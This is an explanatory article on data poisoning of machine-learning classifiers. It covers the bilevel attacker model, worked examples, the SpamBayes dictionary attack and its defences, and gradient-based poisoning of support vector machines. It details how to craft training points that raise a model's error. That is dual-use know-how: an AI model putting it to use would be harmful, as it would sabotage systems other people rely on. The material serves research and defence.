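# Training-time data poisoning: how added training points raise a classifier's error

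## The contest between data owner and attacker

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the resulting machine-learning model makes mistakes. The idea comes from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first attacks to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against an email spam filter. The broadest kind of poisoning, called an indiscriminate or availability attack, is meant to raise the model's error on everyone's inputs. Much of the research on these attacks concerns attackers who control only a few per cent of the data.

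### Training, loss and test error

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, an email filter labels a message "spam" or "legitimate", and a digit reader labels an image with a number from 0 to 9. The developer chooses a family of rules with adjustable numbers, called the parameters θ, and a training algorithm searches for the values that best fit a set of labeled examples. In a linear spam filter, the parameters are one weight per word. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and returns "spam" when the total is above zero.

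Training searches for parameters that minimise a loss, a numerical penalty that changes gradually as the parameters change and stands in for the number of mistakes on the training examples. The number of mistakes stays flat and then jumps, so the algorithm can't use it to tell which way to adjust the parameters. Support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest margin they can, use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m). Here m is a point's margin, which is positive when the classifier has the label right, negative when it has it wrong, and larger in size the farther the point lies from the boundary. A point with m = 2 has a loss of 0, a point with m = 0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and a point far on the wrong side, with m = −30, has a loss of 31. Because the loss has no upper limit, a few extreme examples can outweigh many ordinary ones, and the algorithm will shift the boundary to accommodate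 them.

The owner of the model cares about test error, the share of new examples that the trained classifier labels wrongly. Low loss on the training examples indicates low test error only if the training and new examples come from the same source. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, call this the stationarity assumption and point out that an attacker with some control over the training data can easily break it.

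### The order of moves

Barreno and colleagues treated the security of a learning system as a game in which the attacker's moves are choices of data and the defender's moves are choices of training procedure. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave the poisoning version a precise form:

1. The data owner gathers n clean examples, a random sample from the population that the classifier will later serve. Call this set D_c.
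2. The attacker studies D_c and adds a set D_p of εn further examples. The number ε is the poisoning ratio, so ε = 0.03 means three added points per 100 clean ones.
3. The owner receives the mixture, with nothing to mark which points came from whom, removes whatever looks suspicious and trains on the rest.
4. Fresh examples arrive, and the owner bears the cost of the errors.

The removal in the third step is called data sanitisation. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, break it into parts. The owner first computes a summary of the data, such as the average of each class. The owner then scores every point, for instance by its distance from the average of its own class, and sets a threshold that discards a chosen share of each class. The points that would pass form the feasible set F, and the owner trains the classifier only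 on data points inside F.

The attacker wants the largest possible test error but acts only in the second step. To judge a candidate set of points, the attacker has to work out which model the owner would end up with after filtering and training on it. That puts one optimisation inside another, a bilevel problem:

**Outer problem (attacker):** choose D_p, with εn points, to maximise L_test(θ̂).

In the inner problem, the owner chooses θ̂, the θ that minimises the sum of ℓ(θ; x, y) over all points (x, y) in (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F.

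Here ℓ(θ; x, y) is the loss of the model θ on an input x with label y, and L_test is the test error. When computing the attack, attackers usually replace L_test with the loss on a separate validation set, because the loss has a gradient they can follow. Koh and colleagues also add a penalty on large parameters, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the inner problem, as most practitioners do.

This contest is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower makes the best response. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) tested both orders of play on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.03 and no filter. The poison lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network (a neural network built for images) by 1.11 percentage points when the attacker led and by 0.47 points when the owner led. Much of the attacker's advantage in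 that experiment came from anticipating the owner's retraining.

Anticipation is also what makes the problem hard. The poisoned points do not appear in the test error at all; they influence it only through the fitted parameters. By the chain rule,

∂L_test/∂D_p = (∂L_test/∂θ̂) · (∂θ̂/∂D_p).

The hard part for an attacker is calculating how much the trained model would change if a training point moved slightly. This requires either differentiating the conditions that define the best fit or following the training run itself. Koh and colleagues describe the full problem as non-convex and intractable to solve exactly, and say that even step-by-step improvement can be slow. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) cites this computational burden as the reason attackers turn to faster heuristic methods. A published attack therefore gives only a lower bound on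 the possible damage, and a weak result may reflect either a robust model or a poor search.

### What the attacker may do

In Steinhardt and colleagues' version of the contest, the attacker adds points but does not change existing ones. They limit the attacker this way because datasets constantly take in product reviews, social-media feedback and insurance claims, and submitting a false one may require only a user account, while changing a record the owner already holds requires breaking in first. Lu and colleagues impose the same restriction for the same reason. NIST's definition of poisoning, however, includes modified training examples as well as inserted ones, so two papers that both report "3% poisoning" may have given their attackers quite different powers.

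Any point the attacker adds must be a possible input. A text classifier that works on word counts, for example, accepts only non-negative whole numbers, so the owner can reject anything else without a statistical test. In the basic contest the attacker also chooses the point's label, which fits a review site where the same user writes the text and gives the star rating. Barreno and colleagues note that the attacker loses control of the labels if the owner carefully assigns them by hand. Researchers call an attack that works under that restriction a clean-label attack.

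The contest also depends on how much of the training data the attacker controls. An attacker with arbitrary control of the entire training set leaves the owner with almost nothing to learn from, as Barreno and colleagues concede, so the interesting cases involve partial control. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes control of a large fraction as a very demanding assumption, since the data often come from many separate contributors.

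### What the attacker knows

Steinhardt and colleagues give the attacker the clean training data and complete knowledge of the owner's procedure, including the filter. Koh and colleagues also give the attacker the test set, which the owner does not see in advance. Few real attackers would have all of this information.

These assumptions are deliberately generous to the attacker. Security engineers have held since Auguste Kerckhoffs's work of 1883 that a system should not depend on the secrecy of its design, and a determined attacker can often reconstruct the details anyway. When the attacker's abilities are uncertain, Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate them. There is a further reason to assume that the attacker knows the test set when the attack is targeted. Someone who wants a fake-news detector to pass everything from one particular website has chosen the inputs that matter,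 and so knows what they are. This reason barely applies to an indiscriminate attack, which aims to cause errors on everyone's inputs, but Koh and colleagues found that strong indiscriminate attacks are still possible without access to the test data.

Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge supports claims of safety better than claims of danger. A defence that holds against the best possible attack by a fully informed attacker also holds against a less informed one with the same budget. But an attack that succeeds with full knowledge may not be feasible outside the laboratory.

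Researchers classify attackers by what they know. NIST uses the terms white-box for full knowledge, black-box for little or none, and gray-box for the range between, such as an attacker who knows the type of model but not its parameters. Lu and colleagues use finer categories for indiscriminate attacks. Their strongest attacker has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure. A second lacks only the test data. The weakest has only the training data and can do little more than submit copies of examples with wrong labels, an attack that often fails against deep neural networks.

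An attacker who lacks the owner's data or model can build a substitute. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe this method in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*. The attacker collects a surrogate dataset from the same kind of source, trains a surrogate model on it, optimises the poison against that model and then submits the points to the real target. How well this works depends on the surrogate. On MNIST, Lu and colleagues found that poison they had built against logistic regression, a simple linear method, lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. Poison built against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points. Poison designed for logistic regression itself lowered it by only 2.79 points, so that attack cannot have been the best one available.

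### Targeted attacks, backdoors and "unlearnable" data

Targeted and backdoor attacks also poison training data, but they affect fewer inputs than indiscriminate poisoning does. A targeted attack makes the model wrong only on particular chosen inputs. For example, a company could flood a mail provider with spam that mentions a competitor's name until the filter starts to discard the competitor's promotions. In a backdoor attack, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign, so the attacker must reach both the training data and the later input. A test-time perturbation alters a single input and leaves training untouched. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses a single bilevel formula for indiscriminate and targeted attacks. The attack is indiscriminate if the attacker scores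 the model on data representative of the whole population, and targeted if the attacker scores it on a selected subset. Targeted attackers often want a specific wrong answer, in which case they minimise the loss towards that answer. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the problem then becomes a minimisation inside a minimisation. An owner who has a trustworthy set of clean examples can detect an indiscriminate attack at once by testing the model on them, but targeted and backdoor attacks are harder to notice because they leave ordinary accuracy intact.

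Work on "unlearnable" data looks similar and answers another question. Here the person who alters the data is often its rightful publisher, who wants to stop others from training on it. The publisher adds a small disturbance to every image, or nearly every one, and in the bilevel problem the inner minimisation runs over the altered data alone, without a clean set D_c beside it. One such method, error-minimising noise, ties each disturbance to the label so closely that the network learns the disturbance in place of the picture. Lu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a standard image network called ResNet-18:

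| Share of training images with the disturbance | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.38% |
| 40% | 93.10% |
| 60% | 91.90% |
| 80% | 86.85% |
| 100% | 19.93% |

Nearly all the damage comes in the last step, when the remaining fifth of clean images is poisoned. Until then, the network presumably learned most of what it needed from that fifth. An attacker who only adds points can never reach the bottom row, because the clean examples stay in the set. Even at ε = 1, where the attacker adds one point for every clean one, half the data is clean. The large effects reported in the unlearnable-data literature are therefore very weak evidence of what an attacker with a 3% share can do.

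### A worked example on a line

In the simplest example of the whole contest, each input is a single number. Inputs in the "−" class are normally distributed with mean −1 and variance 1, and inputs in the "+" class are normally distributed with mean +1 and the same variance. The owner has 100 examples of each class, so n = 200. The classifier computes the average of each class and gives a new input the label of the nearer average. Computing the averages counts as training in the sense above because the average of a set of numbers is the value with the smallest total squared distance to them. The inner problem therefore has a one-line solution, and the attacker can solve the outer problem with arithmetic.

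Suppose, for simplicity, that the clean averages are exactly −1 and +1 (an average from a real sample of 100 would typically be off by about 0.1). The boundary is halfway between them, at 0. Each class has 15.9% of its members on the wrong side, so the clean test error is 15.9%.

An attacker with ε = 0.03 may add six points. If the attacker places all six at −20 with the label "+", the "+" examples sum to 100 − 120 = −20 and average −20/106, or −0.19. The boundary moves to −0.59. The classifier then mislabels 34% of the "−" class and about 6% of the "+" class, so with equal numbers of each the test error is 19.9%.

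Placing the same six points at −40 lowers the "+" average to −1.32, which is below the "−" average. The classifier now labels everything below −1.16 "+" and everything above it "−". It is wrong on 98% of "+" inputs and 44% of "−" inputs. Its overall error is about 71%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

| Six added points, all with the label "+" | Average of "+" class | Boundary | Test error |
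| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1.00 | 0.00 | 15.9% |
| at −20 | −0.19 | −0.59 | 19.9% |
| at −40 | −1.32 | −1.16, sides reversed | 71% |
| at −2, the limit of the filter below | 0.83 | −0.08 | 16.0% |

Placing the poisoned points farther away does not always help the attacker. The averages reverse when the six points pass −34.3, and the error peaks just beyond that, at about 74%. If the points move on towards −100 and beyond, the boundary moves left with them until nearly every input is labelled "−" and the error settles at 50%. The attacker has to calculate the owner's response to find the best position, which makes this a small example of the bilevel problem. A single point labelled "+" anywhere beyond −201 is also enough to reverse the averages. Steinhardt and colleagues observe more generally that one poisoned point can in some cases change an undefended model arbitrarily, and they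 consider an owner who trains on everything doomed to fail.

Now suppose the owner discards every point more than 3 away from the true average of its class. A point labeled "+" must then lie between −2 and 4 to survive. The attacker could ruin the classifier with six points before, but now six points have no noticeable effect. Placing them all at −2 lowers the "+" average only to 0.83 and moves the boundary to −0.08, for a test error of 16.0%. No other permitted placement does noticeably better, since six points within these limits cannot move the boundary by more than 0.09. The filter also discards about three clean examples in a thousand.

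That filter is an oracle defence because it uses the true class averages, which a real owner doesn't know and an attacker can't shift. A real owner has to estimate the averages from the mix of genuine and poisoned data, and Steinhardt and colleagues warn that this lets the attacker choose poison that changes the feasible set itself. Six "+" points at −100 drag the measured "+" average to −4.7. A filter of radius 3 around that value removes all six, but it also removes nearly all of the 100 genuine "+" examples, leaving the owner almost nothing to learn the class from. An owner who discards a fixed share of each class, as Koh and colleagues assume, avoids this problem if the share is large enough to cover the six points, because they lie farthest from the shifted average and are removed first. The attacker can respond by moving the points close enough to the genuine data to pass the filter,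 and the damage then depends on how much freedom the filter leaves in placing them.

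## A spam filter disabled through one per cent of its training mail

Organisations regularly retrain their spam filters on the mail their users receive, so anyone can add to the training data by sending an email. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack of this kind on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. When attack messages made up 1% of the training mail, the retrained filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attacker needed to know only what language the victim's mail was in.

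### How the filter scores a message

The programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam* (2002), popularised filters that combine the spam probabilities of individual words. His own missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* (2003), then worked out the formulas that SpamBayes uses. For each word w, the filter finds b(w), the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and g(w), the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The word's raw spam score is

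p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w)).

A word that appears only in legitimate mail scores 0, and one that appears only in spam scores 1. This makes a word seen once, in a single spam message, look like perfect evidence, so Robinson pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·p(w)) / (s + N(w)).

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for a word that has not appeared in training, and s is the weight given to that assumption. With Robinson's suggested starting values, x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word seen once in spam scores 0.75.

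To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores farthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores of these k words by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling the results of separate statistical tests:

H = 1 − χ²₂ₖ(−2 Σ ln f(w))

S = 1 − χ²₂ₖ(−2 Σ ln(1 − f(w)))

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

Here, χ²₂ₖ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. H falls towards 0 when many words are typical of legitimate mail, and S falls towards 0 when many are typical of spam. The final score I therefore runs from 0 (legitimate) to 1 (spam). By default, SpamBayes accepts a message that scores 0.15 or less, labels it spam above 0.9, and labels it "unsure" in between. Strong evidence on both sides gives a score near 0.5, as when someone forwards spam to a friend to discuss it.

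The "unsure" label makes errors harder to count. Nelson and colleagues consider a legitimate message marked "unsure" nearly as bad as one marked spam, because the user must either search a second folder for it or accept an inbox full of unsorted mail.

### Bayesian poisoning before 2008

Attacks on these filters began within two years of Graham's essay, under the name "Bayesian poisoning". The name covered two different things. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on POPFile, another word-based filter, that Graham-Cumming presented at a conference at MIT in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent one user 10,000 messages, each with a hidden remote image that reported whether it had arrived, and trained a filter of his own on the results. This gave him a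 small set of words that could get spam past the user's filter, but the method fails if the user blocks remote images. Both attacks disguised incoming spam and left the filter's training alone, so they would now be called test-time perturbations.

Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, attacked a spam filter's training data two years before the attack that NIST counts as the first. They took 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, and added to each spam message 102 random words from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. They then trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple method that multiplies word probabilities together. Its precision, the share of messages labelled spam that really were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. This implies that the filter blocked roughly 87 legitimate messages before the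 attack and 235 after it. The precision of a version that discarded uninformative words fell from 94.5% to 84.5%.

Stern and colleagues doubted that anyone would carry out such an attack. In their experiment every piece of spam contained the added words, which in practice would require all the major spammers to cooperate. The poisoned filters also caught slightly more spam than before, so any spammer who left the words out would get more mail delivered than the others. An established filter would also change slowly, because it had already counted a lot of clean mail.

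Graham-Cumming tried a different training-time attack in 2006. He flooded a filter with spam messages that each contained one invented word, such as HLAHEJGE, so that every genuine spam word would appear in a smaller share of the spam. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that Bayesian poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat. He recommended regular retraining as a defence, but Nelson and colleagues used regular retraining to get their attack messages into the filter's training data.

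### The dictionary attack

The dictionary attack of 2008 aims to get legitimate mail blocked. The attacker sends messages containing a huge number of ordinary words. The victim, or the victim's software, files them as spam and later retrains the filter, which then counts each of those words as having appeared in spam. Future legitimate messages contain the same words, so the filter gives them higher spam scores.

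The attacker doesn't need false labels, because the attack messages are spam and a careful person sorting the training mail by hand would label them that way. Nelson and colleagues also assumed the attacker couldn't control the message headers, which contain sender and routing details that SpamBayes uses as evidence along with the text.

Suppose the owner has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 100 of the legitimate ones and 2 of the spam. Its raw score is 0.0004 / (0.0004 + 0.02), or about 0.02, which is good evidence that a message is legitimate. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, about 1% of the new total. The word now appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages, a share of 0.0202, and its score rises to 0.0202 / (0.0202 + 0.02), or about 0.50. SpamBayes ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so the word no longer counts as evidence that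 a message is legitimate.

Rarer words move farther:

| Clean messages containing the word | Raw score before | Raw score after | Smoothed score before | Smoothed score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 legitimate, 200 spam | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 100 legitimate, 2 spam | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 legitimate, 0 spam | 0 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| none | undefined | 1 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

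A hundred extra appearances hardly matter for a word the filter has seen 1,200 times, but they reverse the evidence from a word it has seen ten times. The change in the last row is perhaps the most damaging, because a dictionary word the filter had never seen used to be neutral and is now among the strongest signs of spam.

Fisher's method combines these shifted word scores into a message score, I, which determines the filter's verdict. A legitimate message whose evidence consists of ten words from the third row has a score of almost exactly 0 before the attack and above 0.99 afterwards, so the filter blocks it. The attack does less damage if the attacker's word list is incomplete. If the message also contains ten equally good words that the attacker left out, its score after the attack is about 0.41 and the filter marks it "unsure".

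An attacker who can send a fixed number of messages, and doesn't know what legitimate mail the victim will receive, does best to include every possible word in each one. Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without changing any other word's score, and the message score I never falls when the score of one of its words rises. An extra word can therefore only help the attacker, or make no difference if the victim's correspondents never use it. This reasoning solves the bilevel problem without any search, whereas later attacks on spam data from Enron's mail needed heavy optimisation to get past outlier filters.

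### What the attack did to the filter

No message can hold every possible string of characters, so Nelson and colleagues simulated that ideal attack and tested two practical substitutes. One was the 98,568-word dictionary of the Aspell spelling checker. The other was the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of postings from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The two lists share about 61,000 words, but the Usenet list also includes slang and common misspellings that people use in email.

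The mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages built for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference, with 39,399 legitimate messages based on the Enron corpus and 52,790 spam. In the main experiment, the researchers trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these messages, half of them spam, and added enough attack messages to make up between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. They ran each test ten times, dividing the mail differently each time, and measured errors on messages that weren't used for training.

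All three versions of the attack sharply reduced accuracy once they made up 1% of the training mail, or 101 messages. The simulated ideal attack did the most damage and soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. The Usenet list came second, with the 36% error rate, and the Aspell dictionary third. Nelson and colleagues judged that at this point most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. An ordinary spammer would benefit if users turned it off, because they would then see all the advertising.

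In a follow-up published in 2010, the same group broke down the results by label. The training sets were only about a tenth of the size, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 36%, but the attack share was again 1%:

| Attack | Legitimate mail accepted | Legitimate mail marked "unsure" | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
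| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| every word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The last column shows that the poisoned filters caught more spam than the clean one. An owner who monitored only the amount of spam reaching the inbox would think the filter had improved.

The attack makes up one per cent of the messages but a far larger share of the text. With 204 attack messages, 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the clean mail, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. Limiting the length of training messages would therefore make the attack much harder. If the owner trained on no more than 1,000 words from each message, an attacker would need 90 messages to include the whole Usenet list once and about 9,090 to include it 101 times, nearly as many as the whole clean inbox. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge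 the disparity but argue that an owner is more likely to notice the number of messages than the number of words.

The attack's effect on other spam filters depends on how they use the word scores. BogoFilter and SpamAssassin, two other widely used programs, learn in much the same way. But SpamAssassin combines the learned score with other rules, so poisoning the learned part might not change its final decision.

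### Rejecting messages by their measured effect

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which tests each new message before the filter trains on it. The filter's owner draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from existing mail. One filter trains on the 20 alone and another on the 20 plus the new message, and the owner counts how many more of the 50 the second filter gets wrong. After five such draws, the owner discards the message if the average increase in errors is too large. The training set is small because one message is nearly 5% of a set of 21 but would have little measurable effect among 10,000.

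The first trial used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, each repeated 15 times. Training on any attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter correctly accepted by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the validation set, while ordinary spam messages reduced it by at most 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam, although the gap is narrow for such small samples and the researchers called the trial preliminary.

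The 2010 follow-up used 100 messages for training and 100 for validation, and the defence again caught every dictionary message. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. When there was no attack, the defence reduced the share of legitimate mail accepted from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, presumably because some genuine spam confuses the filter. Training took about a hundred times as long because the defence retrained several filters for each message. The group also warned that RONI might reject a new kind of spam that the user had labelled correctly, because it looked unlike earlier spam.

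RONI can only detect harm that shows up in the validation mail. Nelson and colleagues' focused attack fills spam with words the attacker expects in one particular future message, such as the names and products of a rival bidding for a contract. With 300 attack messages sent to a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets. The validation mail may look nothing like the rival's bid, so RONI has little harm to measure. In the follow-up, RONI removed only 7% of focused attack messages when the attacker guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. Even then, the filter marked 79% of the targeted messages as spam or "unsure".

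A second defence leaves the attack messages in the training mail and adjusts the filter's score thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when the scores are wrong. The filter's owner trains it on half the mail, scores the other half, and uses the results to set new thresholds. In the 2008 trial, this kept legitimate mail from being marked as spam at every attack size, but the filter marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail.

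Both defences assume that the attacker wants legitimate mail blocked and that the attack messages enter the training set labelled as spam. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) added a third attack, which gets spam delivered to the inbox. The 2008 paper had already suggested that an attacker might do this by getting poisoned messages into the training set labelled as legitimate.

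## A single crafted training point against a support vector machine

The dictionary attack needed no search, because adding a word to an attack message could only help the attacker. Against most classifiers, the attacker has to calculate where to place a point. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to calculate this for a support vector machine (SVM) and presented the first optimised poisoning attack on one. In its example runs on handwritten digits, adding one crafted image to a training set of 100 raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%.

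### The search

As in the basic contest, the attacker knows the clean data and the training procedure and picks the new point's label. The label stays fixed during the search, so only the point's position, x_c, can vary. The search runs as follows:

1. Copy a training example from one class and give the copy the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM on the clean data plus the copy, and measure its hinge loss on a separate validation set.
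3. Calculate which small movement of x_c would raise that loss fastest.
4. Move x_c a short, fixed distance in that direction and retrain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the loss stops rising noticeably.

A digit image is a list of 784 pixel values, so "moving" it means lightening some pixels and darkening others. The attack calculates the best direction for each step with a formula that needs only the model already trained. Finding that direction by changing each pixel in turn and retraining would take 784 training runs per step.

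### How the trained model responds to one point

The formula follows from the fact that training has finished. At the best fit θ̂, the training loss is as low as it can go, so its slope with respect to the parameters is zero:

Σ ∇_θ ℓ(θ̂; x_i, y_i) + ∇_θ ℓ(θ̂; x_c, y_c) = 0.

The sum runs over the clean points, and it also takes in any penalty on large parameters. If the attacker moves x_c slightly, the last term changes, and θ̂ has to shift to bring the total back to zero. Differentiating the equation with respect to x_c gives

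H · ∂θ̂/∂x_c + ∇_x∇_θ ℓ(θ̂; x_c, y_c) = 0,

and therefore

∂θ̂/∂x_c = −H⁻¹ ∇_x∇_θ ℓ(θ̂; x_c, y_c).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, including the attack point's contribution. It measures how strongly the training data constrain the parameters, and weakly constrained parameters move further when the attack point moves. The mixed derivative ∇_x∇_θ ℓ measures how much the point's effect on the parameter gradient changes as the point moves. Multiplying the resulting derivative of θ̂ by the slope of the validation loss with respect to θ̂ gives, by the chain rule, the direction in which to move the attack point to raise that loss.

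A model with one parameter shows the formula at work. The model predicts y as θx, and training minimises the squared loss ½(θx − y)². The clean data are five points at x = 1 with the label +1 and five at x = −1 with the label −1. The best θ is the sum of all the products xy divided by the sum of all the x², which is 10/10 = 1. The attacker now copies a point at x = 1, labels the copy −1 and slides it along the line. The fitted parameter becomes

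θ = (10 − x) / (10 + x²).

| Position of the added point | Fitted θ |
| --- | --- |
| no added point | 1 |
| x = 1 | 0.82 |
| x = 2 | 0.57 |
| x = 10 | 0 |
| x = 20.5 | −0.024 |
| x = 100 | −0.009 |

At x = 1, the curvature H is 10 + 1 = 11. The slope of the added point's loss with respect to θ is x(θx − y), and the derivative of that slope with respect to x is 2θx − y, or 2(0.82) + 1 = 2.64. The formula gives −2.64/11 = −0.24. Differentiating the fraction directly gives the same value, −29/121.

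The gradient is reliable only close to the current position. From x = 1, it predicts θ = 0.58 at x = 2, and retraining gives 0.57. At x = 10, it predicts −1.34, but the true value is 0. The attacker therefore has to take short steps and retrain after each one.

Suppose the owner classifies new inputs at −1 and +1 by the sign of θx. The classifier makes no mistakes while the added point is to the left of x = 10, and gets every input wrong once the point is to the right of x = 10. The validation loss rises steadily, so the search keeps moving the point right until x = 20.5.

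A search that starts at x = −2 moves the point left, because the validation loss rises in that direction. θ falls to 0.18 at x = −10 and 0.07 at x = −20, but it never reaches zero, and the classifier never makes an error, even though the validation loss ends up nearly as high as on the other side. Depending on where it starts, gradient ascent may reach only a local maximum of the loss. Even the highest loss may not produce the most errors.

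### Using the support vectors

The general formula uses the second derivative of the loss, but the hinge loss consists of two straight lines that meet at a kink, so its second derivative is zero on either side and undefined at the kink. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied the formula to an SVM anyway and found that it greatly overestimated the effect of removing a training point. When they replaced the hinge with a closely matching smooth curve for the calculation, the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.95 with those measured by retraining.

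Biggio and colleagues avoided second derivatives of the loss by using the conditions that hold at an SVM's optimum. The SVM scores an input as f(x) = w·x + b and chooses w and b to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)),

where C sets how heavily training penalises points that violate the margin. At the optimum, w is a weighted sum of the training points, w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, and each weight α_i depends on where its point lies:

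| Where the training point lies | Condition | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| beyond the margin, on the correct side | y_i f(x_i) > 1 | α_i = 0 |
| exactly on the margin | y_i f(x_i) = 1 | between 0 and C |
| inside the margin or misclassified | y_i f(x_i) < 1 | α_i = C |

When the attack point moves a little, the points on the margin have to stay on it, and the sum of all the α_i y_i has to stay at zero. Write K for the dot product of two inputs, Q_ij for y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j), and s for the set of points on the margin. Differentiating the two conditions gives

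Q_ss ∂α_s + y_s ∂b = −α_c ∂Q_sc

y_sᵀ ∂α_s = 0.

If 20 points lie on the margin, these are 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns, the changes in the 20 weights and in b. Solving them gives the change in each validation point's score, and adding up the changes for the points that incur a loss gives the gradient. The final formula in the 2012 paper is missing a minus sign, and anyone who implements the attack has to restore it, or the search will lower the validation loss instead of raising it.

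The right-hand side contains the attack point's weight, α_c. If the point moves beyond the margin on the side that matches its label, α_c falls to zero, the gradient vanishes and the search stops. A copy with a flipped label is a convenient starting point because it is usually on the wrong side, with a positive weight.

The equations also hold only while every training point stays in its row of the table. The longest step that keeps them all there is hard to calculate, so the researchers used a small fixed step and updated the SVM from its previous solution each time. The same method works on SVMs with curved boundaries, which replace the dot product K with another measure of similarity, called a kernel. The attacker only needs to know how K changes as x_c moves. This matters in practice because an attacker can submit an image but not a point in the more complex space to which a kernel implicitly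 maps it.

Biggio and colleagues tested how good the local maxima were by running the attack on two overlapping clouds of points in a plane, with 25 training points in each. They also trained a separate SVM for each possible position of the attack point to map the loss completely. With a straight boundary, the search ran to the corner of the permitted square, because the loss keeps growing as the point moves away. With a curved boundary, it stopped at a good local maximum that was also the position with the most errors in the area. The digit experiments could not include the same check, because mapping the loss this way is not feasible in 784 dimensions.

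### One image among a hundred

Those experiments used three pairs of MNIST digits: 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. For each pair, the researchers trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 random images and gave the attacker 500 more for validation. The attack started from an ordinary digit with the wrong label, which raised the classifier's error significantly less than the crafted image did. The crafted images looked like blurred mixtures of the two digits. The foot of the 7 straightened towards a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise that resembled a 0.

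The rise to 15–20% comes from selected runs, each the best of five searches from different starting images, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. When the researchers ran the search without restarts and averaged over many random training sets, the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error. A typical crafted image must therefore do much less harm than those in the selected runs. The error grew steadily as the attacker added points, but it varied widely between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small training and validation sets. They also optimised the points one after another, so optimising them jointly might raise the error further.

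The small training set also helped the attacker because 100 images cannot determine 784 pixel weights. The images span at most 100 directions, and only the penalty on w constrains the weights in the others, so a new image that points in one of those other directions can easily change the classifier. Koh and Liang observed something similar in their own attack, which pushed training images in directions where the rest of the data varied little. They expected attacks to become harder with more training examples.

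In the one-parameter model, a single added point quickly loses influence as the number of clean points grows. With 1,000 clean points instead of ten, an added point at x = 2 leaves θ at 0.99, and the attacker must place the point at x = 1,000 to bring θ to zero. Such a point would be easy to spot among inputs of −1 and +1. In the digit experiments, however, the owner removed nothing, and the only limit on the attack point was a bound that the researchers set because the loss has no maximum. Steinhardt and colleagues later attacked SVMs under the condition that every added point had to pass a filter.

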